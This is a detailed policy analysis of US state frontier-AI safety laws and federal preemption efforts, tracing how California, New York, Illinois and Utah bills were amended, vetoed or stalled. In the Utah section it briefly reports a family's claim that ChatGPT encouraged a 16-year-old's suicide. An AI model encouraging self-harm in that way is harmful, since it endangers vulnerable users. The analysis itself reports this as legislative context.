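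AI capabilities have changed faster than Congress has legislated, and a federal ceiling set in 2027 could stop states from responding to a danger nobody foresaw. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, complained that the June draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the federal bill is good evidence for that. Its list of framework topics closely follows SB 53, and its audit clause repeats whole sentences of SB 315. Congress would have had less to copy if states had waited. But the state laws have produced few results so far, so nobody yet knows how well the copied wording works. No auditor has started work in Illinois, and California keeps its incident reports secret.

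Opponents of preemption would leave more to the federal government than their rhetoric suggests. On 22 November, the National Governors Association called for a framework in which the federal government oversees risks of national and international scope and states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia proposes a similar division, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states handling children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, the federal government would be mainly responsible for the subject of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Yet Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports because Congress has not acted.

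The disagreement over frontier safety is partly about whether a federal standard should take effect before states give up their own laws. A state has little reason to trade its law for a federal one that is weaker or not yet in force. On the December panel, Butler suggested that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle any remaining clashes through ordinary conflict preemption. If the federal standard were that strong, companies could follow it nearly everywhere, and states would have less reason to add to it.

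### State clauses that make room for federal rules

The enacted laws can already avoid duplicate work without preemption, because each has a clause that lets federal rules stand in for state ones. Under SB 53, a developer using this option must declare it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it has also broken the California act, so the state can still punish it. The state can also stop accepting the federal rules if they become weaker.

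The reporting rules in H.R. 9925 would almost certainly qualify in California, because they set a 72-hour deadline and the state allows 15 days. Under a federal floor, this clause would save companies from filing a second report, and no court would have to decide which law was more protective.

The Illinois clause is riskier because it lets federal rules replace the whole act. H.R. 9925 probably does not meet the clause's condition that federal audits cover incident reporting, because the federal auditor checks the developer's framework, which must describe how the company responds to incidents but need not mention reports to the government. If the Illinois agency accepted the federal act anyway, a developer could claim to have satisfied the state's whistleblower rules by following a federal law that has none. Illinois could then lose more through its own clause than through Section 9(b).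 It could avoid this by letting each federal rule replace only the matching state duty, as California does.

SB 53 also preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, cannot add its own reporting duty. California's legislature evidently accepted that overlapping rules have drawbacks, at least within the state.

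### The Congress that sits from January 2027

H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January if it hasn't passed by then, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). No text of the revised bill had been published by 29 November, so a December vote looked very unlikely.

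DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the sponsors argued in June that such a policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". The new Congress makes bipartisan agreement both more necessary and harder to reach. Democrats will control the House, where a ceiling on state laws would face stronger resistance. Some conservatives dislike preemption too, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A floor might pass the House, but it would leave in place the stricter state laws that President Trump's administration has spent a year opposing, and he could veto it.

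Both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing, according to Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whom Saxena quoted in September. Agreement on those duties would not settle what happens to state laws that go further. Of the three speakers on the December panel, Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one, and Schruers expected only some movement. Developers should therefore plan for New York's law to take effect as written on 1 January, and probably plan to comply with the Illinois audit rule a year later.

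## How four bills were rewritten on the way to a governor's desk

Two years of bargaining over four bills shaped the wording of the state laws that Congress might displace. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, while SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 became law after heavy rewriting. CSIS finds that as these bills advance, they tend to lose their most controversial provisions and become more alike. This history gives some support to the idea that only bills with light requirements pass, but Illinois fits that idea badly, and the four cases are too closely connected to prove much.

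### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have imposed its heaviest duties before a model's training began. A developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", in the bill's words as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Later, the developer would have had to undergo yearly audits and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

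The bill also covered companies that don't train models. According to CSIS, operators of large computing clusters would have had "know-your-customer" duties like those of banks, and auditors would have had legal obligations too. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found all this too burdensome at the time. The EU AI Act's negotiators never considered compulsory shutdown or duties for computing providers.

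Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harm caused by their models. This liability would have applied only if the attorney general showed that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties. Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum penalty as 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the first penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the cap in SB 53.

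Supporters thought critics exaggerated the burden. The blogger thezvi argued that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That nearly describes SB 53, but it plays down the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, which no later version of these laws has kept.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and several advocacy groups backed the bill, but much of the industry opposed it. In public letters in August 2024, OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead, while Anthropic, which had won some of the amendments it asked for, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to the unofficial site California Compute, the Senate voted 32 to 1 for an earlier version in May 2024. Both chambers later approved the final text.

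The governor vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that bad actors should face severe consequences, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

His main complaint was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's strict standards did not depend on how people used a model. They would have applied to a large system doing only the most basic tasks, even if nobody used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI's capabilities and risks were developing.

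A bill that met these objections would have been different, but not obviously lighter. Covering small models as well as large ones would have brought in more companies. Rules about use would have been closer to Colorado's AI Act, with duties for businesses that deploy AI. The message does not mention the shutdown duty, the audits or the size of the penalties, although these were among the provisions opponents disliked most. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had all supported the bill, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide.

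### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts to provide the evidence he had called for. The final version of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill. It treated transparency as the foundation for other safety measures, because researchers and officials cannot study risks that companies do not disclose. It also recommended whistleblower protections, an incident-reporting system, and testing of models by independent experts, who would receive legal protection.

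Wiener used the report as a plan for SB 53. The bill's rules on published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers all have counterparts in the report. Outside checks were harder to agree on, and the July 2025 audit clause was removed before the final vote. The enrolled text only requires developers to disclose whether and how they use outside evaluators.

The July clause also differed from the experts' recommendation, because it called for an audit of whether the developer had complied with its own rules rather than a test of what the model could do. Wiener could therefore cite the report in support of outside scrutiny in general but not of this audit. That may have made the clause easier to give up.

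The legislature made other concessions between July and September. It took away the attorney general's power to update definitions and raised the revenue threshold at which the full list of duties applies. But it also broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50 and giving the smallest frontier developers a few duties.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law did little about his chief complaint. It kept the compute threshold, and its revenue test exempted smaller companies from the main duties even if they had a frontier model. Like SB 1047, it applied regardless of how customers use a model. CSIS thinks the July version's clause on risks from less wealthy developers could have eased the governor's worry about small models, but the clause was gone by September, and Newsom signed the bill without it.

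One explanation is that the burden of the duties had mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggested. Another is that his situation had changed. He now had an expert report to rely on, the US Senate had just rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and the large developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. But a bill drafted only to satisfy the veto message would have been broader than the SB 53 he signed, so veto messages are an unreliable guide to what a governor will accept.

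In his signing statement, quoted by Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". New York used it as one within three months.

### RAISE between June and December

New York's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have banned deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a $100 million model. An early version also required outside checks, but CSIS reports that this provision met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text.

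Governor Hochul had until 1 January 2026 to act. While she waited, California enacted SB 53, which gave her a finished text to use in negotiations. The chapter amendment she negotiated replaced much of the June wording with California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, removing the deployment ban was perhaps the most important change. Suppose Northfield, the invented software firm, found that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen. The June text would have barred it from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable, whatever it published. It may release the model under the final text if it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own framework.

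The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the clause on distilled models, probably because legislators had seen the gap in it, according to CSIS.

The amendment also strengthened parts of the bill. It added model reports and developer registration, and Future of Privacy Forum judges that the new framework said more about governance and safeguards than the June text's safety protocol. The June definition of critical harm had stricter tests of causation and counted only harm that reasonable precautions could not have prevented. The amendment adopted California's definition, which has neither limit, so developers must consider a wider range of risks. The amendment added loss of control over a model to those risks and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

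New York also stayed stricter than California on the deadline for incident reports, the penalties for repeated violations and the agency's power to make rules. Hochul's negotiation removed the state's power to forbid a release and greatly reduced the possible financial penalties, but left New York with somewhat more information and more supervision than California.

A difference in procedure helps explain why RAISE survived and SB 1047 did not. California's governor cannot amend a bill, so Newsom had to accept SB 1047 with its shutdown duty or veto the whole bill. In New York, Hochul could sign RAISE on condition of a rewrite. Without that option she might have vetoed it, and RAISE would now look like a second failure of a strong bill. Some part of SB 1047 might have become law in 2024 if Newsom had had the same option.

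### Three rival bills in Illinois

In 2025, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech rewrote one of his own bills as an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act" (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to House Bill 3506*, 2025). The bill failed, but by early 2026 Illinois legislators had introduced at least three different approaches to regulating frontier models.

SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, was the most protective of the industry. It would have shielded developers from liability when a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow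 EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

The shield would have covered ordinary carelessness. If Northfield's engineers forgot to run a safety test, and the model then helped terrorists kill 1,000 people, victims' families would probably have had no claim, because forgetting is neither intentional nor reckless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter under the law on highly dangerous activities. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

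Anthropic preferred SB 3261, by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, and its House counterpart, Didech's HB 4705. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) already required third-party audits of large frontier developers. It also required these developers and the providers of large chatbots to have plans to protect children. Munis reports that the bill made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress or physical harm.

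Another bill resembled SB 53. The summary in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) describes published frameworks, incident reports to the state's emergency agency and a technology department that recommends new definitions, but mentions no audit. The bill had the same title as the eventual law. SB 315 seems to combine the two bills, taking its structure from the California-style one and its audit from the one Anthropic supported, although no published account of the drafting confirms this.

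### How the audit passed

The combination came out of private talks. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, Moore (2026) reports that the Senate held two very long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, took part in the private discussions. Edly-Allen then set aside her own stricter bill in favour of SB 315, a switch she attributed to "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. The frontier bill lost its child-protection rules but kept the audit.

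OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said state laws in California, New York and Illinois were creating "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal rules. Anthropic said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that it had been the first AI lab to support the bill.

The trade groups did not follow. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). The bill's text contradicts that objection, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Kudon's answer was that AI companies are growing so fast that $500 million will soon not be much money. He also complained, accurately, that Illinois was breaking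 with the idea of three states sharing one framework. His complaint shows that by May 2026 part of the industry was defending SB 53's wording as a standard that other states should not exceed.

Republican senators raised a more practical problem. John Curran, their leader, told a committee on 13 May that nothing in the bill would prevent "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor. The sponsors responded with amendments that specified who could conduct an audit, what it should cover and how to protect confidential material. They also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert reports that these changes drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the Senate Republicans. A week later, a committee approved the second amendment 13 to 0, with Curran voting in favor (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 315*, 2026).

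NetChoice, another technology trade group, still considered the audit premature. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked the House on 26 May to delete the audit requirement or first commission an independent study of whether anyone could perform the audit. The study was a reasonable suggestion because there were no settled standards.

Other parts of her testimony seem to describe a different bill. Bos wrote that SB 315 prohibited the release of models with "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and covered behaviour that would cause a child severe emotional distress. The House did not amend the Senate's text, so the committee was considering the version that became law, which contains neither provision. The language about children resembles SB 3261. Bos also warned that developers would avoid Illinois, but the law covers companies based elsewhere,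 such as OpenAI in California, so moving would not exempt them.

Didech said that House lawyers and a working group of legislators had checked whether suitable auditors existed (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). They found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms capable of the work, and were "comfortable keeping it in the bill". Malackowski and Malackowski, in a later paper on the supply of auditors, were less optimistic about both kinds of firm. But the legislators had at least checked, and they had given the market about 19 months to develop.

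According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed the replacement text on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after the filing. The House divided only on a procedural vote, agreeing by 66 to 29 to suspend one of its rules. Illinois governors can return a bill with proposed changes, but Pritzker signed this one unchanged.

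The vote totals are weak evidence of support for the audit. No floor vote in either chamber was on the audit alone, and a member who disliked it might still have wanted the rest of the bill. Eight Republican senators sponsored the bill, but only one, Sue Rezin, had signed on before the Senate voted. The others joined after the House had passed it without opposition, when there was little risk in doing so. Still, the audit requirement, which had been dropped from bills in two states, drew no votes against this bill in the House.

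### Changes at each stage

The table covers the main changes. The California and New York entries come mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS, and the later Illinois ones from Schweikert's reports. The first and fourth rows compare separate bills, so "dropped" there means the later bill left the provision out.

| Stage | Dropped | Weakened | Kept | Added or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
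| SB 1047 (2024) to SB 53 as enacted | Shutdown capability; precautions before training; yearly audits; duties for computing providers | Incident deadline from 72 hours to 15 days; penalties | Compute threshold; written safety document; whistleblower protection | Revenue test; loss of control as a listed risk |
| SB 53, July to September 2025 | Audit; attorney general's power over definitions | Revenue line from $100 million to $500 million; some incidents count only if they cause harm | Published framework; whistleblower protection | Casualty threshold from 100 to 50; short list of duties for smaller developers |
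| RAISE, June 2025 to March 2026 | Deployment ban; clause on distilled models | Maximum penalties, by 90% | Compute threshold; 72-hour deadline | Model reports; registration; new office; loss of control; casualty threshold from 100 to 50 |
| Illinois SB 3261 to SB 315 | Child-protection plans | | Audits; incident reports; whistleblower protection | |
| SB 315, 11 May 2026 to final text | | Main duties delayed from 2027 to 2028 | Audit; 72-hour deadline | Rules on auditors and confidentiality; registration and fees |

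### Whether only light bills pass

The first three rows support the idea that bills get lighter on the way to a governor's desk, but the idea has several problems as a general rule.

Four bills are a small sample, and two of them had the same author and the same governor. The three laws are also not independent. Hochul deliberately adopted California's wording, and Illinois legislators said they had modelled their bill on the other two. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which RAISE and the Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards SB 53 once it had become law in its final, less controversial form. If that is right, the similarity of the laws mostly shows that states copy a text that has already passed, and doesn't show that each state tried something stronger and found it impossible.

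The rule also leaves out where the strong bills failed. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE both passed both chambers of their legislatures, and governors then stopped or rewrote them. The evidence about legislatures is therefore weaker than it looks. It also suggests that a governor, who has a whole state's economy to think about and perhaps further ambitions, can matter more than the average legislator.

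Timing may also have mattered. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when few people outside the field worried about what frontier models could do. By the time Illinois voted, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find security flaws, and three leading companies had reported that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon, according to testimony by Scott Wisor of Secure AI that Schweikert quotes. A shutdown duty might have done better in 2026 than in 2024, but none of these four bills tested that. The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the Illinois result, because it happened days after Pritzker signed.

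Illinois is the clearest counterexample to the idea that lighter bills are more likely to pass. Its legislature took a template that two other states had already passed and added a substantial duty that both had rejected. The state's lightest proposal, SB 3444, was a liability shield backed by OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the field. It never became law, and its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, later joined the sponsors of SB 315.

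SB 315 could also be called light, which would preserve the rule. In a written statement that Schweikert quotes, Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, described the bill's requirements as modest relative to the technology and as what lawmakers had thought "politically achievable". The audit only checks companies against their own promises and a few statutory duties. But if every bill that passes counts as light because it passed, the rule cannot be wrong and doesn't help anyone drafting the next bill.

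None of the three enacted laws lets a state stop a company from releasing or running a model. Neither SB 1047's shutdown duty nor RAISE's deployment ban became law, and Illinois added an inspection of paperwork and controls but no veto over releases. Legislators seem able to add duties to disclose and verify, but both attempts to restrict releasing or running models have failed so far, and two cases are limited evidence.

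It is also undecided whether the template will in practice be a minimum that states build on or the most they require. Iwry worries that modest rules could become the long-term norm. CSIS expected that Michigan's bill might lose its audit clause, as California's had. But in May 2026 Gounardes, a sponsor of New York's weakened act, introduced a bill to add third-party verification, which would restore some of what the act had lost.

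### The companies' part in the outcome

Another possible explanation for these histories is that the laws look alike because a few companies shaped them to fit what they were already doing. If so, how strict a duty is matters less than whether the leading developers will accept it.

CSIS reports that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on nearly all the frameworks it compared. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, before any state required it. In 2025, while legislators were working on the state bills, Anthropic published a model law on transparency for them to use. In Illinois, the companies' representatives joined private negotiations, and the sponsor abandoned her stricter bill after hearing about red lines, although she did not say whose they were.

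This reading also explains Illinois better than the theory about light bills does. The audit was new, but the two developers that lobbied hardest on the bill both accepted it. Large companies might even prefer that an outside auditor confirm their claims, especially if they can choose the auditor. The groups that kept opposing it represented the broader technology industry, including many firms that would never need an audit.

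The laws only partly match company practice, however. The Seoul commitments included a pledge to hold back models with unacceptable risks. New York's June text would have turned something close to that pledge into law, but the final text left it out. If lawmakers had simply written existing promises into statute, this one should have been easy to include. The laws reproduce the writing and publishing parts of company practice but leave the decision to release a model to the company. This fits CSIS's observation that companies want flexible rules that leave such choices to them.

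Some provisions went beyond what companies proposed. CSIS found requirements to secure models against theft in every framework it examined except Anthropic's. All three laws require large developers to describe how they protect model weights, so the drafters did not just copy Anthropic's proposal. Companies probably didn't ask for New York's registration fees or Illinois' penalties of up to $3 million either.

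The companies also disagreed with each other, and OpenAI changed its position. It opposed SB 1047, and The Next Web described SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once fought. By April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson was citing the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York as proof that it supported safety rules, according to Munis. That month it was still backing the liability shield in Illinois. In May it supported SB 315, including the audit provision, and in August it asked California to make SB 53 cover more incidents. Anthropic supported legislation more consistently, and in Illinois it backed a stricter bill than the one that passed.

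These shifts make it hard to tell whether the companies' support or the concessions came first. OpenAI may have supported SB 315 because it had come to want a common standard, or because the negotiations had removed the parts it could not accept. If the concessions led to its support, then the number of supportive companies at the end is weak evidence of who had power at the start.

None of the four bills became law with every leading developer opposed until the governor signed, which would be the most informative case. SB 53 comes closest, because it passed despite OpenAI's resistance, but Anthropic endorsed it a few weeks before Newsom signed it. SB 1047 failed even though it had Anthropic's qualified approval. Bills with one large company's support have therefore both passed and failed. The Illinois bill is the only one that both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported before the legislature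 voted.

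## Bills that stalled, and what stopped them

Most state AI bills never become law. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 bills and 131 enactments in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, a success rate of about 12%. PYMNTS reports more than 1,200 bills and 145 enactments for the same year, which is also about 12%.

### Failure rates

Totals like these can differ depending on what counts as one bill. New York's two chambers often give the same proposal separate numbers. In Steptoe's tracker, for example, 18 New York entries on civil liberties and consumer protection cover 25 bill numbers. The RAISE Act and its amendment could count as one law or two.

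Anyone counting AI bills also has to decide which bills concern AI. Illinois' SB 315 was still a lending bill in 2025, so a count of that year's AI bills would probably have left it out. Illinois and several other states also carry bills over from the first year of a session to the second, so a bill that had not passed by the end of 2025 had not necessarily failed. The 12% therefore understates how many bills eventually pass, though probably not by much. CCIA also has an interest in a high count, because a large number of bills supports its argument that companies face too many state rules.

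There appears to be no published count of frontier bills alone, so this one is rough. In 2025 and 2026, legislators in at least eight states introduced similar frontier bills. California, New York and Illinois passed theirs. Utah's died, sponsors in Nebraska and Tennessee narrowed theirs to chatbots, and Michigan's and Massachusetts' are still pending. With four other frontier proposals that failed in Illinois and a licensing bill that failed in New York, the total is 13 proposals, of which three (23%) became law.

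That is nearly double the rate for AI bills in general, but one more law or a few more forgotten bills would change it a lot. At least frontier bills don't look unusually likely to fail. Steptoe's list has 37 entries on civil liberties and consumer protection in five states, and none had become law by 3 August 2026. Twenty-nine had failed, California's governor had vetoed two, and six were still pending in California.

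### What Utah's HB 286 would have done

The best-documented failure is Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee. It closely followed California's SB 53, using the same compute threshold and placing its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan, summarise their risk assessments before releasing a new model, and report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days.

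The bill went further than SB 53 on penalties, whistleblowers and child safety. According to a machine-written summary on the website of Better Utah, an advocacy group, the amended bill set penalties of up to $3 million for repeat offences and let whistleblowers sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill also required a child protection plan for any chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

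The child-safety part of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) had a drafting problem, at least in the version Fiefia introduced. Its definition of a child safety *risk* covered death or injury "including as a result of self-harm", but its definition of a child safety *incident*, which triggered the duty to report, omitted those words. A company could have argued that it had to plan for a suicide but not report one. Yet Fiefia was inspired by the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

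Both definitions also depended on whether a human who behaved like the chatbot would have been acting "intentionally or recklessly". Lawyers would have had to infer an imaginary person's state of mind from a chat log. That might be possible in an extreme case, but it would be hard to do within 15 days.

### How HB 286 died

On 27 January 2026, a House committee endorsed an amended version of the bill by eight votes to none, with two members not voting, according to the committee's report to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

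Published accounts of what happened next contradict each other. PYMNTS and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) both have the bill dying in the state Senate. The list of official actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows that it never got there:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Committee endorsement, 8–0 |
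| 5 February | House "circles" the bill, setting it aside without a vote |
| 12 February | Date of the White House memo |
| 3 March | Bill goes from the House calendar to the Rules Committee |
| 6 March | House strikes the enacting clause and files the bill; session ends |

The list has no entry for a withdrawal, so HB 286 died in the House without a floor vote. The mistake about the Senate may come from confusion with HB 438, a separate bill by Fiefia on companion chatbots. HB 438 passed the House by 68 votes to 1 but lost in the Senate by 15 votes to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

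The memo, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence long. It says the office is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no reasons, proposes no amendments and does not mention a lawsuit or federal money.

The Utah House set the bill aside a week before the date on the memo. The memo therefore can't have caused that decision, though it may explain why nobody brought the bill back. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), which reports that Majority Leader Casey Snider made the motion to set the bill aside, wrongly places the decision days after the memo.

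Private pressure may have started earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, cites an unnamed source who said that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. An official had reportedly told him that no change would be enough. If so, the pressure began a few days before the House circled the bill. But this is one person's account, and it is about pressure on Fiefia, not Snider.

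Utah's legislative leaders also raised objections, though these may not have originated with them. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore said it departed from Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Fiefia had told the committee that his bill would not affect AI development. The bill prescribed no training method, but a safety plan for a frontier model inevitably concerns how the company builds the model.

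The national security objection is weaker. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Schultz worried about state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". But the duties in HB 286 fell on companies, and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain what they were.

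Governor Spencer Cox publicly defended the right of states to regulate AI, so a veto threat does not seem to have stopped the bill. But he may have supported only half of it. KUER quotes him contrasting companies that develop models to compete with China, which he seemed willing to leave alone, with those that sell sexualised chatbots to children.

Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate, told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to "doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Her claim is plausible but unproven. The House had already stopped the bill before the memo, and leaders explained their objections to reporters only afterward, when it was convenient to agree with the White House.

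Whatever the exact cause, HB 286's failure is evidence against the idea that light bills pass. The bill had a Republican sponsor in a Republican state, and nobody on the committee voted against it. It was also close to a law that California had already enacted, and David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, had praised Governor Hochul for moving New York's law closer to California's. Model Republic's opinion piece *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* points out that HB 286 would also have let federal incident-reporting rules replace Utah's, and that the president had promised in his executive order to spare child-safety laws.

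After the session, Fiefia told KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* that he would work with industry to refine the approach. By December he was planning to reintroduce a bill, this time as a state senator. Separating the child-safety rules from the frontier rules may not be enough to pass a bill, since HB 438 was already a separate child-safety bill that legislative leaders supported, and it failed too. The federal FRONTIER Act would, however, leave state protections for minors in place.

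### Frontier bills that became chatbot bills

White House officials had more visible success in Tennessee. Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 began as a transparency bill like those in California and New York. On 7 April he told a committee that it "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (April 2026). He said the new version covered "only chatbots" and did not regulate a company simply for being a frontier developer.

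Yager's public explanation is better evidence of federal influence than anything from Utah, because he named the cause himself and had no obvious reason to invent it. In Nebraska, Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 was also narrowed from a frontier bill to a chatbot bill after White House officials spoke to lawmakers, but she did not comment on the reason.

If a bill is narrowed until it places no duties on frontier developers and then passes, a tracker still records it as an AI law, so a count of failures can easily miss it.

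AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri stalled because of resistance from the administration, but it doesn't describe the bills or the administration's contacts with the states. In Florida, House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take up a bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, and told reporters that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. The bill covered matters such as parental controls and the use of people's likenesses, not frontier models.

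### Michigan and Massachusetts

Michigan's HB 4668 has been stuck since a committee approved it in September 2025, far longer than Utah's bill was stuck. It will lapse if it does not pass by the end of the year, when the legislature's two-year session ends. There is much less evidence about the cause than there is for Utah's bill. Companies might dislike the audit clause, the Republican sponsor might lack support from leaders, or the legislature might have put other business first, and the delay is consistent with all three explanations.

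In Massachusetts, S. 2630 did not pass as a standalone bill. The immediate obstacle to the frontier act in the economic development bill is procedural, because House and Senate negotiators must first settle the whole borrowing package. They may also have to decide whether to keep the AI rules, which the House and Governor Healey had not accepted by August.

Members who would not have voted for a separate frontier bill may vote for a package that contains the AI rules and also pays for projects in their districts. But the rules can then fail because of a dispute about money, or negotiators can trade them away in private. If the package passes with the rules, it will be hard to tell from the vote how many legislators wanted them.

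### Connecticut's SB 5

Industry opposition did not stop SB 5, Connecticut's AI law with whistleblower protections. The trade group CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. Lamont signed the bill.

The letter proves that one trade group wanted a veto and did not get one, but not that lobbying has little effect. By 7 May the legislature had finished its work, so only a veto could still stop the bill. Getting a clause deleted in March leaves less evidence than failing to get a veto in May. Public defeats therefore tend to make industry look weaker than it is, while the lack of public explanation when a bill stalls can make industry look responsible for every failure.

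### The obstacles compared

The table separates documents and public records from participants' claims. A statement made in a public hearing counts as public record, although the speaker could still be wrong about why the bill stalled.

| Obstacle | Documents and public records | Participants' claims | Evidence that it stopped or cut back a frontier bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's veto, or threat of one | Veto of SB 1047; Hochul's rewrite of RAISE | | Strong |
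| Federal pressure | Memo on HB 286; Yager's statement on SB 2171 | Calls to Fiefia; memo "doomed" HB 286 | Strong in Tennessee, moderate in Utah |
| Federal funding condition | Executive order | | Weak |
| Industry lobbying | CCIA's failed request on SB 5 | "An army of full-time lobbyists" in Vermont | Weak for outright defeats, better for changes to a text |
| Short, part-time sessions | Utah's calendar | Legislators with other full-time jobs | Weak as the sole cause |
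| Few expert staff | Virginia commission's finding | | None for a particular bill |
| Fear of acting alone | | HB 286 would have driven AI firms from Utah | Weak |

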